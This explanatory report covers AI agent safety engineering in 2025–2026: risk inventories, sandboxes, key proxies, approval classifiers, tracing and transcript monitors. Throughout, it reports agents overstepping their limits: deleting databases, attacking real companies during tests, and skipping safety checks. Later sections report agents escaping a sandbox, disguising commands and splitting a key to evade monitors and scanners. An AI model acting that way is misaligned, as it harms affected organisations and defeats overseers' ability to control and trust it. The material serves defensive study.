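For each model, ordinary hazards caused harm more often than prompt injection did. Wang, Alam and colleagues emphasise this result, but their figures for malicious tools, another kind of attack, suggest the opposite. An agent that installs a package containing hidden malware usually has no reason to suspect it. The replications also measure how often harm occurs, not how severe it is, so they don't show whether accidents or attacks do more damage overall.

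### The new inventories

Security organisations have written lists of what can go wrong with agents. The best known comes from OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) present the list as a response to chatbots turning into systems that plan and act. OWASP (2025) chose the ten entries through more than a year of review, with contributions from over 100 researchers, users and technology suppliers. The list therefore reflects expert judgement, including that of companies that sell protection, and does not rank risks by measured harm.

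Kumar and colleagues wrote rules for matching real incidents to the entries. The last column below applies those rules to the question of whether an entry requires an attacker:

| Entry | What it covers | Attacker required? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | Yes |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool unsafely | No |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Misuse of keys, logins or inherited permissions | No |
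| Supply chain | A hostile or altered tool, package or model | Yes |
| Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should not be able to | No |
| Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored information affects later decisions | No |
| Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges, alters or intercepts a message | Yes |
| Cascading failures | A fault spreads to other agents or systems | No |
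| Human trust | A person acts on wrong or deceptive output | No |
| Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully outside its intended role | No |

The list uses security terms, but it also covers ordinary accidents. The PocketOS deletion fits the third entry, and the storage agent's deletion of the ledger fits the second, "tool misuse". But that label is too general to help the storage company find the flaw in its 32-day rule. The entries also overlap. Kumar and colleagues assigned each incident about two entries on average, so counting incidents by entry wouldn't show which risk is most common.

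The list also goes with least agency, a principle that Auth0, a company that sells login software, presents as the next step after least privilege. Least agency limits both what an agent can reach and how much it may decide and do by itself. The storage company could leave the deletions to AWS's clean-up feature, which follows fixed rules, and use the agent only to ask owners about doubtful volumes. It would lose little, since checking whether a volume has been idle for 32 days doesn't require a language model.

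ATLAS, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of how attackers exploit AI systems. EC-Council, which sells security training, counts 16 tactics (what an attacker wants to achieve), 170 techniques and 57 case studies in it. MITRE (2026) announced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project that extended ATLAS's coverage of agents and language models. Zenity, a security company, contributed some of the agent techniques, which it had collected from its own attack research and other published work. Users can filter the techniques by maturity.

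This makes ATLAS useful for planning a mock attack, but accidents with no attacker don't fit easily into it. A company that used ATLAS as its only risk inventory could miss the kind of failure that destroyed the databases at Replit and PocketOS.

NIST, the US standards agency, has published a general framework for managing AI risk (2023) and a classification of attacks on machine learning (2025). Kumar and colleagues note that both, like OWASP's list and ATLAS, categorise risks and techniques rather than record actual events. Unlike the classification, the framework is broad enough to include accidents, but it applies to every kind of AI, so a company still has to work out the hazards of its own agent.

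### Three rows for the storage agent

A published list can suggest rows for a company's own inventory. The details have to come from people who know the system:

| | Needed data | Borrowed key | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent can delete the only copy of data that the company needs | The agent can act with permissions meant for other work | The agent can delete a volume because of text that nobody has verified |
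| Cause | The rule treats 32 idle days as proof that nobody wants a volume | An engineer left a powerful key in a file that the agent can read | A label is out of date, or an attacker wrote it |
| Safeguard | The volume's owner must confirm, and deleted volumes stay recoverable for 120 days | Each key allows one kind of action in one account, and the agent's machine holds no other keys | A separate program checks the ownership register before it allows a deletion |
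| Detection | Owners get a weekly list of deleted volumes, and an engineer restores one each month | An alert goes out when any key except the agent's own deletes a volume | A weekly test uses a dummy volume with a false label |
| Owner | Head of finance systems | Head of security | Head of storage |

The safeguard for needed data is set at 120 days because the longest normal gap between uses is about 90 days. The head of finance systems owns that row because the storage engineers cannot know when the ledger will next be needed.

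A row like this can also help the agent directly. In another experiment, Wang, Alam and colleagues added a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the production database. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm was between 83% and 98%, and repeating a rule didn't prevent most of it either. The warning works only for a hazard that someone has already identified, and even 2% is too high for an agent that runs every night and could delete the accounts.

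## 2025 to 2026: Hardening the environment in which AI agents run

In the experiments by Wang, Alam and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 2% of sessions even when warned of the exact hazard. To limit the damage in such cases, engineers harden the runtime environment (the machines, networks, accounts and permissions an agent works within).

### Why a rule in a prompt only advises

A rule in a prompt is one more piece of text for the model to take into account, and its wording can matter a great deal. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on ordinary tasks with no attacker. When the prompt included a statement of consent, the agent never went beyond what the user had authorised. Without that statement, it exceeded its authorisation in 17.1% of the same scenarios. But a good score on a set of scenarios does not guarantee that an agent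 will follow instructions in practice. Replit's agent deleted a database after repeated instructions to change nothing.

A rule enforced by the environment applies regardless of how the model interprets it. If the storage-cleaning agent's key can't delete volumes in the finance account, the storage service refuses any command to delete them, however good the agent's reasons seem. Anthropic describes this as supervising what an agent can do, and points out that any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail.

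Microsoft came to the same view after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. It describes four failures, none of which involved an attacker:

- The agent's temporary login to GitHub expired. It worked out how to get a new one, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for later.
- It had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the test image to a public text-recognition service.
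- It came across a customer's secret credential in some code. It repeated the credential in its report and stored a copy in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
- It had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because it remembered a similar case that had been safe.

In Microsoft's first design, the program that controlled the agent ran on the same machine as the code the agent wrote, so the agent could read that program and might have changed it. Microsoft moved the policy checks, credentials and tool set-up to a separate system that the agent can't access. The agent now has a small virtual machine where it can install and run any software. If it tries to upload a screenshot, the network blocks the request.

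Microsoft sums this up as "the environment is the policy". The phrase fits the first two failures better than the others, because reading the customer's code was part of the investigation and the agent had valid permission to shut the machine down.

### Sandboxes, from the inside out

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to confine the effects of what runs in it. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much software the agent shares with the host machine. The operating system's kernel matters most, because a bug in it can let the agent escape.

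The lightest type restricts a single process. The operating system stops the agent's program, and anything it starts, from opening certain files or network connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a version for Claude Code in which commands can change files only in the working folder and reach the network only through a proxy, a go-between program outside the sandbox. Anthropic found that this cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. Such restrictions add little overhead, and *Sandlock* (2026) presents a similar tool designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. But the agent still shares the machine's kernel, and it can ruin the contents of any folder it can write to. Coverage can also be incomplete. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, while the program's built-in file tools run directly on the user's machine.

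A container gives a program its own view of files, network connections and other processes, so an agent in one container can't normally see what is in another. Companies already use containers widely, although setting one up is a lot of work for a task that takes 50 milliseconds. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug therefore affects all of them.

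A user-space kernel adds a layer between the container and the real kernel. The best known is gVisor, an ordinary program that receives the container's requests to the operating system and handles or filters them first. Anthropic uses it for Claude.ai, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI security. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slows sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. These delays are negligible for an agent that waits up to three seconds for each reply from its model, but significant for a job that reads terabytes. Some software build tools also have compatibility problems with gVisor. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Airlock* that gVisor has had bugs of its own.

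A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which the processor's hardware isolates from the host's kernel. To reach the host, an agent would have to break out of the program that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker, a common choice, starts a microVM in a few hundred milliseconds. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that AWS and companies that host agents, such as E2B and Vercel, use Firecracker to run customers' code. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers for its agent because it wanted each agent to have its own kernel.

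Even a virtual machine can fail to contain a model that is good at breaking into systems. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped a standard virtual machine often enough to remove "all doubt". Each extra feature, even a display, adds code that may have a flaw, so a virtual machine for agents should have as few features as possible.

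Abdollahi and colleagues put the supervisor, the program that checks the agent's requests, in a second virtual machine. Special processor features protect each machine from the other and from the host computer. Even if the agent takes full control of its own machine, the supervisor can still refuse its requests and keep a log that the agent can't alter. In their prototype, file access and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, but network throughput fell by at least half. The design needs processors with these features, but the researchers tested it on a development board that only approximates them. They also state that the design can't detect when a permitted action is a bad idea.

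All these barriers are made of software, and mathematical proof can rule out some of the bugs in it. Engineers can write a proof that a software library has a particular security property, and a computer then checks every step. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, whereas a test tries only some. It can show, for example, that a library never reads memory beyond the end of a list, the error behind CrowdStrike's outage. Such proofs take a lot of expert work, and each one covers only the property it states, so a proof about memory wouldn't show that someone had left a network connection open.

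In the storage example, a sandbox would keep the agent from finding an engineer's forgotten key, as the agent at PocketOS did, and from editing its own monitor. The sandbox wouldn't protect the finance team's ledger, because the ledger is outside it and the agent would delete the ledger by sending a permitted command to the storage service.

### Outbound traffic and keys

Blocking outbound traffic by default means the network refuses every outgoing connection except those to approved addresses. This stops an agent from uploading data to an unknown site, downloading malware or interfering with somebody else's computers. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, because the agent can't fetch a new software package until someone approves the source.

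The approved addresses remain a risk. Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent with any network access can still leak whatever it can read. If a company approves all of GitHub, the agent can send code to a stranger's repository as well as the company's own. A stricter proxy can check the exact repository and the type of request, but someone has to write and maintain many more rules. The storage agent would need only the addresses of the model provider, the storage service and the register of who owns each volume.

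An agent also needs keys to use these services. If a key is inside the sandbox, any program there can copy it, including one that the agent downloaded by mistake. Microsoft's solution is to give the sandbox a stand-in that is worthless elsewhere:

1. A tool in the sandbox asks for a login in the usual way and receives the stand-in.
2. The tool sends its request, with the stand-in attached, to a proxy outside the sandbox.
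3. The proxy checks that the request belongs to the current task step, goes to the approved destination and performs the approved operation.
4. If it does, the proxy swaps the stand-in for a short-lived real key and forwards the request. The stand-in then stops working.

Anthropic uses a similar proxy for the online version of Claude Code. The proxy also checks that the agent is sending code to the right branch of a project. If the real key never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there. But someone has to configure the proxy for every service. The proxy also becomes an attractive target for attackers, and if it fails, every agent that depends on it stops.

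Secrets can still reach the model in ordinary data, such as a password in a log file. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes them before the model reads the text. A shared agent can also let people do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. For example, a trainee could ask it to delete a volume that the trainee couldn't delete directly. Microsoft therefore limits each session to what the person asking is allowed to do.

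Each stand-in could allow the storage agent to delete only one numbered volume, and only if a separate program had confirmed that the volume's owner agreed. A stolen stand-in would then be nearly useless. However, the proxy would still allow the deletion if the owner confirmed the wrong volume.

### Separate accounts and delayed deletion

Companies can also keep staging, production and backups in separate accounts, so that a key for one doesn't work in the others. A mistake during a staging task then can't affect live data. Separate accounts require more administration and some duplicate equipment. The staging copy also tends to fall behind production, which makes tests less realistic.

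The storage agent has to delete things in production, so separating staging doesn't help it much, but a separate backup account does. Production systems could be allowed to add copies to that account, but not to delete any or shorten how long they are kept. The main weakness is a person or program with keys to both accounts, since one mistake or theft could then affect both the original and the copy. Backups may also preserve data that was already wrong.

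Delayed deletion keeps a deleted volume recoverable for a set period, which is 120 days according to the storage agent's inventory. At 20 deletions a night, the company would be keeping 2,400 deleted volumes at any time. If each costs $10 a month, the company would spend $24,000 a month on volumes that nearly everyone agrees are useless. If 18 of the 20 came from the test account and needed only 30 days, the company would keep 780 volumes, for $7,800 a month.

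The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. It can't undo a leak, and it may conflict with a legal duty to erase customers' data. The agent also must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted volumes, because the protection would then depend on the agent's judgement.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off. It had begun checking after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day.

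Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find secret information on another machine in a fictional company's network. According to the prompts, everything was a simulation and the models had no internet access, but they could in fact reach the internet. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, neither knew that the connection was open.

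| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's systems |
| An internal research model | It broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

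Anthropic could reach only two of the three affected organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. Axios later corrected its article, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to clarify that the models had used an existing connection and had not escaped.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many from other kinds of tests and from training, and found no other case as serious.

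The six runs in the July report were one in every 23,500. If all the runs had been alike, a trial of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one that ended this way. Watching the models' behaviour was therefore a poor way to discover the open connection. An engineer could have found it in seconds by trying to load a web page from inside the sandbox. Reading the documents might not have helped, because both companies believed the network was closed.

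### The practices of August 31

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had paused its cybersecurity tests while it added other layers. It moved its riskiest sandboxes to stronger isolation and built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, to stop a run when a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets online. A search of recent internal tests found other incorrect sandbox settings that models had used, though none had led to external harm.

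Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, the keys stay outside, and someone verifies all this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to escape while people watch closely, ideally inside a second sandbox.
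- The testers confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- A monitor follows each run and ends it if the model leaves that scope.

When a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that went too far.

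The practices also call for testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". When the claim of no access turned out to be false, it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The instruction still makes sense if the network is open, although it does not block access.

### Operational failure or misaligned reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs the model). On this reading, the models held a false belief and did what their task required. By September, the company had revised its view and also saw two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow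 task.

The evidence for the later reading comes mostly from replaying parts of the transcripts with changes. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more readily that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a fair target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

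The internal research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring after the replays, because in most of them it kept going.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of scope, and ran each model on it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Sonnet 5. These percentages are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that thought they were in a simulation were right this time. But a network setting can't easily explain why the models differed so much in the same exercise.

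July's reading on its own supports spending on verifying network settings and supervising outside partners. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reaches a similar conclusion because one partner built all four tests, and calls this a supply chain problem. September's reading adds a reason to spend on training. Anthropic had developed exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but it left them out of the final training of Mythos 5 because it feared they made the model lazy and its staff found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

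For these tests, isolating the network was a better first step than retraining the models. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the network had been closed, and closing it takes little work. Retraining takes months, and Anthropic never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Even the improved models misbehaved in about a third of the simulated runs.

But isolation works only when an agent doesn't need outside access. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately connected it. The storage agent can't be isolated, because it needs access to production to do its job. Better training would also reach everyone who uses the model, including companies that never check their settings.

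Explaining away evidence is a familiar danger when an agent's job is to delete unused storage volumes. If the ownership register is down, the agent might decide that a volume is probably no longer needed, much as Microsoft's agent decided that a shutdown was probably safe. Training can make this mistake rarer, but a program outside the agent can block every deletion while the register is down, whatever the agent decides.

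### People or classifiers as approvers

Many companies have relied on a person to approve each action, but measurements from 2026 suggest that this works badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline, known as approval fatigue, is similar to the problem Bainbridge described.

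Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that people approved. People blocked only six that it allowed, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The comparison probably overstates the classifier's advantage somewhat, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow an action. A quick first check blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check of the blocked actions reduces that to 0.4%. The second check also lets more bad actions through. In a set of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate after both checks could easily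 be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" something may not have agreed to every deletion that follows.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier on deliberately vague requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. It missed 81% of the unsafe actions overall and 92.9% in clean-up tasks. The agents often made the change by editing a project file, which the classifier doesn't check. Microsoft found a similar gap, in which an agent could reach a blocked action through another tool. Even among the actions that the classifier did check in Ji and colleagues' tests, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these were unusually hard cases, and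 Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the storage agent's deletions is wrong. At 20 a night, that makes about seven a year. If the measured rates carried over, which is far from certain, the results would be:

| Check on each deletion | Share of bad actions it stops | Wrong deletions that get through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7.3 |
| A person, as in Anthropic's study | 13.6% | 6.3 |
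| The classifier, on the same clear dangers | 89% | 0.8 |
| The classifier, on Ji and colleagues' vague requests | 19% | 5.9 |

None of these is good enough to protect a ledger without a way to get it back.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against its newest models with the classifier on. Willison would like more independent confirmation. The attempts were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be.

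Even people may be unable to tell whether an agent was authorised to act. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether office agents had been authorised to make 106 changes. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings and reached no clear majority on 28 of the changes. More precise rules help. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) gave classifiers examples of what each rule did and did not cover. With these examples, one model caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Each check took about an eighth of a second, and a thousand checks cost 46 cents. Beno works for a company that sells such checks, and the test cases were synthetic.

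A command's text may not reveal what it does, either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that, depending on a settings file, removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The paper's system runs each command in a sandboxed copy of the workspace, shows the effects to a separate model, and then keeps or discards the result. In one set of tests, harm fell to 6.7%, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems. In another, where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%, and the system blocked only 1% of the harmless versions of those tasks. But it can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. In the storage company's case, the volume belongs to an outside service, so the company could try out a deletion only if that service offered its own trial run.

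Microsoft currently lets its agent read freely, requires a person to approve each change, and prohibits deletions. The company is building a separate check that would let low-risk changes through, based on what the action does, what it affects and how recent the evidence is. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People may review an agent's proposals better if they get fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of its requests for single actions but 39% of its plans. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. The storage company could have its agent send each owner a monthly list showing when each volume was last used, and delete only the volumes that the owner ticks.

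## 2025 to 2026: Observing what AI agents do

An agent can make mistakes even within the limits its environment sets, and someone then has to find out what it did. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, as it was after the PocketOS deletion. Steinder and Franke add that ordinary programs report their status faithfully, whereas a capable agent under pressure may claim a success that never happened. They therefore want the platform that runs the agent to record its actions.

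### What the record needs

A website's trace shows which program called which, and an engineer can read the code to see what each program does with its input. An agent may do different things with the same input, so Wang, Pei and colleagues recommend recording the content of every step, along with the agent's memory and the state of its surroundings. To reconstruct an action, an engineer needs:

- the versions of the prompt and the model, because a change to either can change what the agent does
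- every tool call, with its exact request and result
- the identity the agent used, meaning which key or account
- any approval, with the name of the person who gave it and what that person saw
- whatever the agent read from its memory
- the state of the world before and after the action

Suppose the storage-cleaning agent deletes the finance team's ledger before the company has added any of the safeguards in its inventory. A short trace might look like this:

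| Time | Step | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | Start agent | Session 8841, prompt version 14, model name and version, no approval required |
| 02:00:03 | Tool: list volumes | Key "cleaner"; 20 volumes idle for 32 days or more, including number 417 |
| 02:00:09 | Read memory | Note from 2023: "417 holds old test data" |
| 02:00:11 | Model call | Written reasoning: idle for 41 days and only test data, so safe to delete |
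| 02:00:14 | Tool: delete volume | Key "cleaner"; volume 417; result: success |
| 02:00:20 | Check state | Volume 417 gone; no snapshot; ownership register lists the finance team |

A separate program writes the last row, which is the only one that shows anything wrong. The trace also suggests two causes, the 32-day rule and the outdated note. An engineer can test them by rerunning the model call, say 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the agent deletes the volume just as often without the note, correcting the note won't help. The test only works if the company has kept the exact prompt and the provider still offers that version of the model.

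### A row of successes

The storage service returned "success" because it had carried out the command. It had no information about whether anyone needed the volume.

Wang, Pei and colleagues describe two similar failures. In the first, a patient asks an agent to move a medical appointment but keep the old one until a new time is confirmed. The agent cancels first and then can't find a new time. In the second, an agent that handles expenses classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it. In both cases, every tool call can return a success code, and the expenses agent's trace shows the usual steps in the usual order.

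The appointment error is fairly easy to catch automatically, because a program can check that no cancellation comes before a confirmation. No such rule would catch the sightseeing tour, so a person or another model has to read the receipt and judge what it was for. The ledger case is in between, because a program can compare each deleted volume with the ownership register, but only if somebody keeps the register up to date.

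### OpenTelemetry's names for agents

Companies often use several agent programs and monitoring tools, which need the same names for the same events. If one program records a "tool call" and another records an "action", a search for one term will miss the other. The OpenTelemetry project publishes shared names, known as semantic conventions.

The OpenTelemetry project as a whole is mature. @IT's *誕生から7年「OpenTelemetry」が異例のスピードでCNCFの“卒業”に なぜ支持されるのか* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project, moved it to "Graduated" status on May 21, 2026. Graduation requires wide use in live systems and an outside security audit.

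The names for AI agents are less settled. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is marked "Development", so the names may still change. In May, Greptime (2026), a database company, found no public date for a stable version. TrueFoundry, which sells tools for running AI models, reports that the conventions have since moved to their own repository and are still in development. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also marks the record of a model call as "Development", although OpenObserve, another vendor, considers the names for simple chat requests mature.

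The conventions are already usable. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, lists operation types such as starting an agent, running a tool and retrieving information, and it requires an identifier that links all the steps of a session. A company still has to add the other fields it needs, such as the date when someone last attached a volume. It should also stay on a fixed version of the conventions, because an alert that searches for an old name will find nothing after an update.

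Adding all this recording code to an agent program takes a lot of engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents write it. A separate tool checks the records the code produces, and engineers review the plan and the code.

Operators can also record an agent's activity at a gateway, a go-between that every request to a model or tool must pass through. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes one that logs the identity behind each tool call and whether the call succeeded, failed or broke a policy. The agent's program needs almost no changes, but the gateway doesn't record actions that bypass it, such as a command the agent runs inside its own sandbox.

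### What the records cost

A trace that stores every prompt in full can become large, because an agent typically sends the model the whole session so far each time it needs a decision. If each of 100 steps adds 10 kilobytes of text, the session contains one megabyte, but the trace takes up about 50 megabytes because it stores the first step 100 times, the second 99 times, and so on. Storing only the new text at each step avoids this repetition, but an engineer must then reassemble the prompt to see what the model received.

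Some companies save money by keeping only a sample of traces, which Snowflake warns can leave gaps when an investigator needs the data. The company should also keep the storage agent's traces for at least the 120 days it keeps deleted volumes, because the finance team might not notice a wrong deletion for 90 days.

Privacy is harder to deal with. According to OpenObserve, the conventions leave out the text of prompts and replies unless a company chooses to record it, because it often contains personal data. Without the text, the trace of the ledger's deletion would not include the note from 2023 or the model's reasoning. The company could store the text separately and let only a few investigators read it.

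Traces can also contain secrets. If an agent opens a settings file with a password in it, the trace records the password, and more people may be able to read the trace than the original file. The trace may also outlast the file. A filter can remove anything that looks like a secret before the trace is stored, but it will miss some secrets and may delete a harmless string that an investigator needs. It is safer to keep secrets out of the agent's reach.

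### How a transcript monitor works

A trace is useful once somebody suspects a problem. Finding problems in thousands of sessions that nobody has time to read requires a transcript monitor, a program that reads an agent's record and flags anything that looks wrong. The monitor is typically another language model, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, explains. Designs vary, but the steps are usually something like this:

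1. The monitor receives the user's request, the agent's commands and their results, and the agent's written reasoning if it is available.
2. Its instructions describe what to look for. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody approved.
3. The monitor assigns a severity level and gives a reason.
4. Fixed rules decide what each level triggers, such as an entry in a file, a task for the next working day, a page to the security team or a pause in the agent's work.
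5. A person reads the flagged session and decides whether the problem is real. Engineers use these decisions to improve the monitor's instructions.

UK AISI used a monitor to look for models cheating on tests. Over several rounds, it revised the monitor to reduce false alarms and then checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand. It treats the resulting counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

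The timing of the check determines what it can prevent:

| When the monitor runs | What it can do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Block the action | The agent has to wait, and the monitor can't see what comes next |
| During the session | Pause the agent | Some harm may already have happened |
| After the session | Alert a person | It can only help with repair and prevent a repeat |

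A two-second check before each of 500 actions would add almost 17 minutes to a session. Companies can reduce the delay by checking only risky actions in advance, such as deletions and payments.

Wang, Pei and colleagues compared correcting an AI agent's mistakes during a run with correcting them afterwards. They built 32 small tasks, such as updating the right customer's order, ran each three times, and planted a mistake in 72 of the 96 runs. Some mistakes had effects that could not be undone. Without any correction, 25% of the runs ended with the correct result and 50% included an unsafe action. A repair step after the agent had finished raised the share of correct results to 99%, but half of the runs still included an unsafe action. A monitor that could interrupt the agent halfway reduced that share to 12.5%. In the remaining cases, the agent took the irreversible action before the next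 check.

That monitor caught all 72 mistakes and raised no false alarms in the 24 clean runs. The researchers had designed the mistakes, so mistakes in a live system would probably be harder to catch. Zero false alarms in 24 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, which would make a monitor useless in a large company.

### OpenAI's internal monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its staff use. It covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. After an agent had acted, the monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

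The trade publication IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor had been running for five months by then and had read tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, or roughly seven a day. Many came from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Two teams reviewed them, one responsible for safety oversight and one for security incidents.

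The monitor found that agents had misbehaved by disguising commands so that monitors wouldn't recognise them, and by calling other copies of themselves to get round a restriction. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had any goal beyond finishing the task, and thought they were too eager to finish it. These cases don't fit neatly into either category of failure, because the agents were working against a safeguard in order to do what their users had asked.

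OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as others. This is a fairly easy test, since employees report only what they happen to notice, and it leaves out anything that both they and the monitor missed. The monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups. In 30 million sessions, 0.1% would be 30,000, and unusual faults seem likely to occur in unusual set-ups like these.

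A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots. If both classify an idle volume as unneeded, the monitor will not flag its deletion. OpenAI's staff said they also ran other monitors over the same sessions, including some based on older models.

Thirty minutes is quick for a human review. The PocketOS agent needed nine seconds to delete the database.

### From single actions to whole sessions

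OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company changed its approach. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that was built to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. This model often kept trying when a sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's chat system. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the results. In another case, an automatic scanner detected a login key and blocked the model's attempt. The model then split the key into two disguised pieces and openly wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

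Checking actions one at a time works poorly here, because each step can look acceptable. The storage agent might have permission to detach idle volumes, correct labels, and delete any unattached volume labelled as a test. If it does all three to the finance volume, it deletes the ledger without breaking a rule about any single step.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

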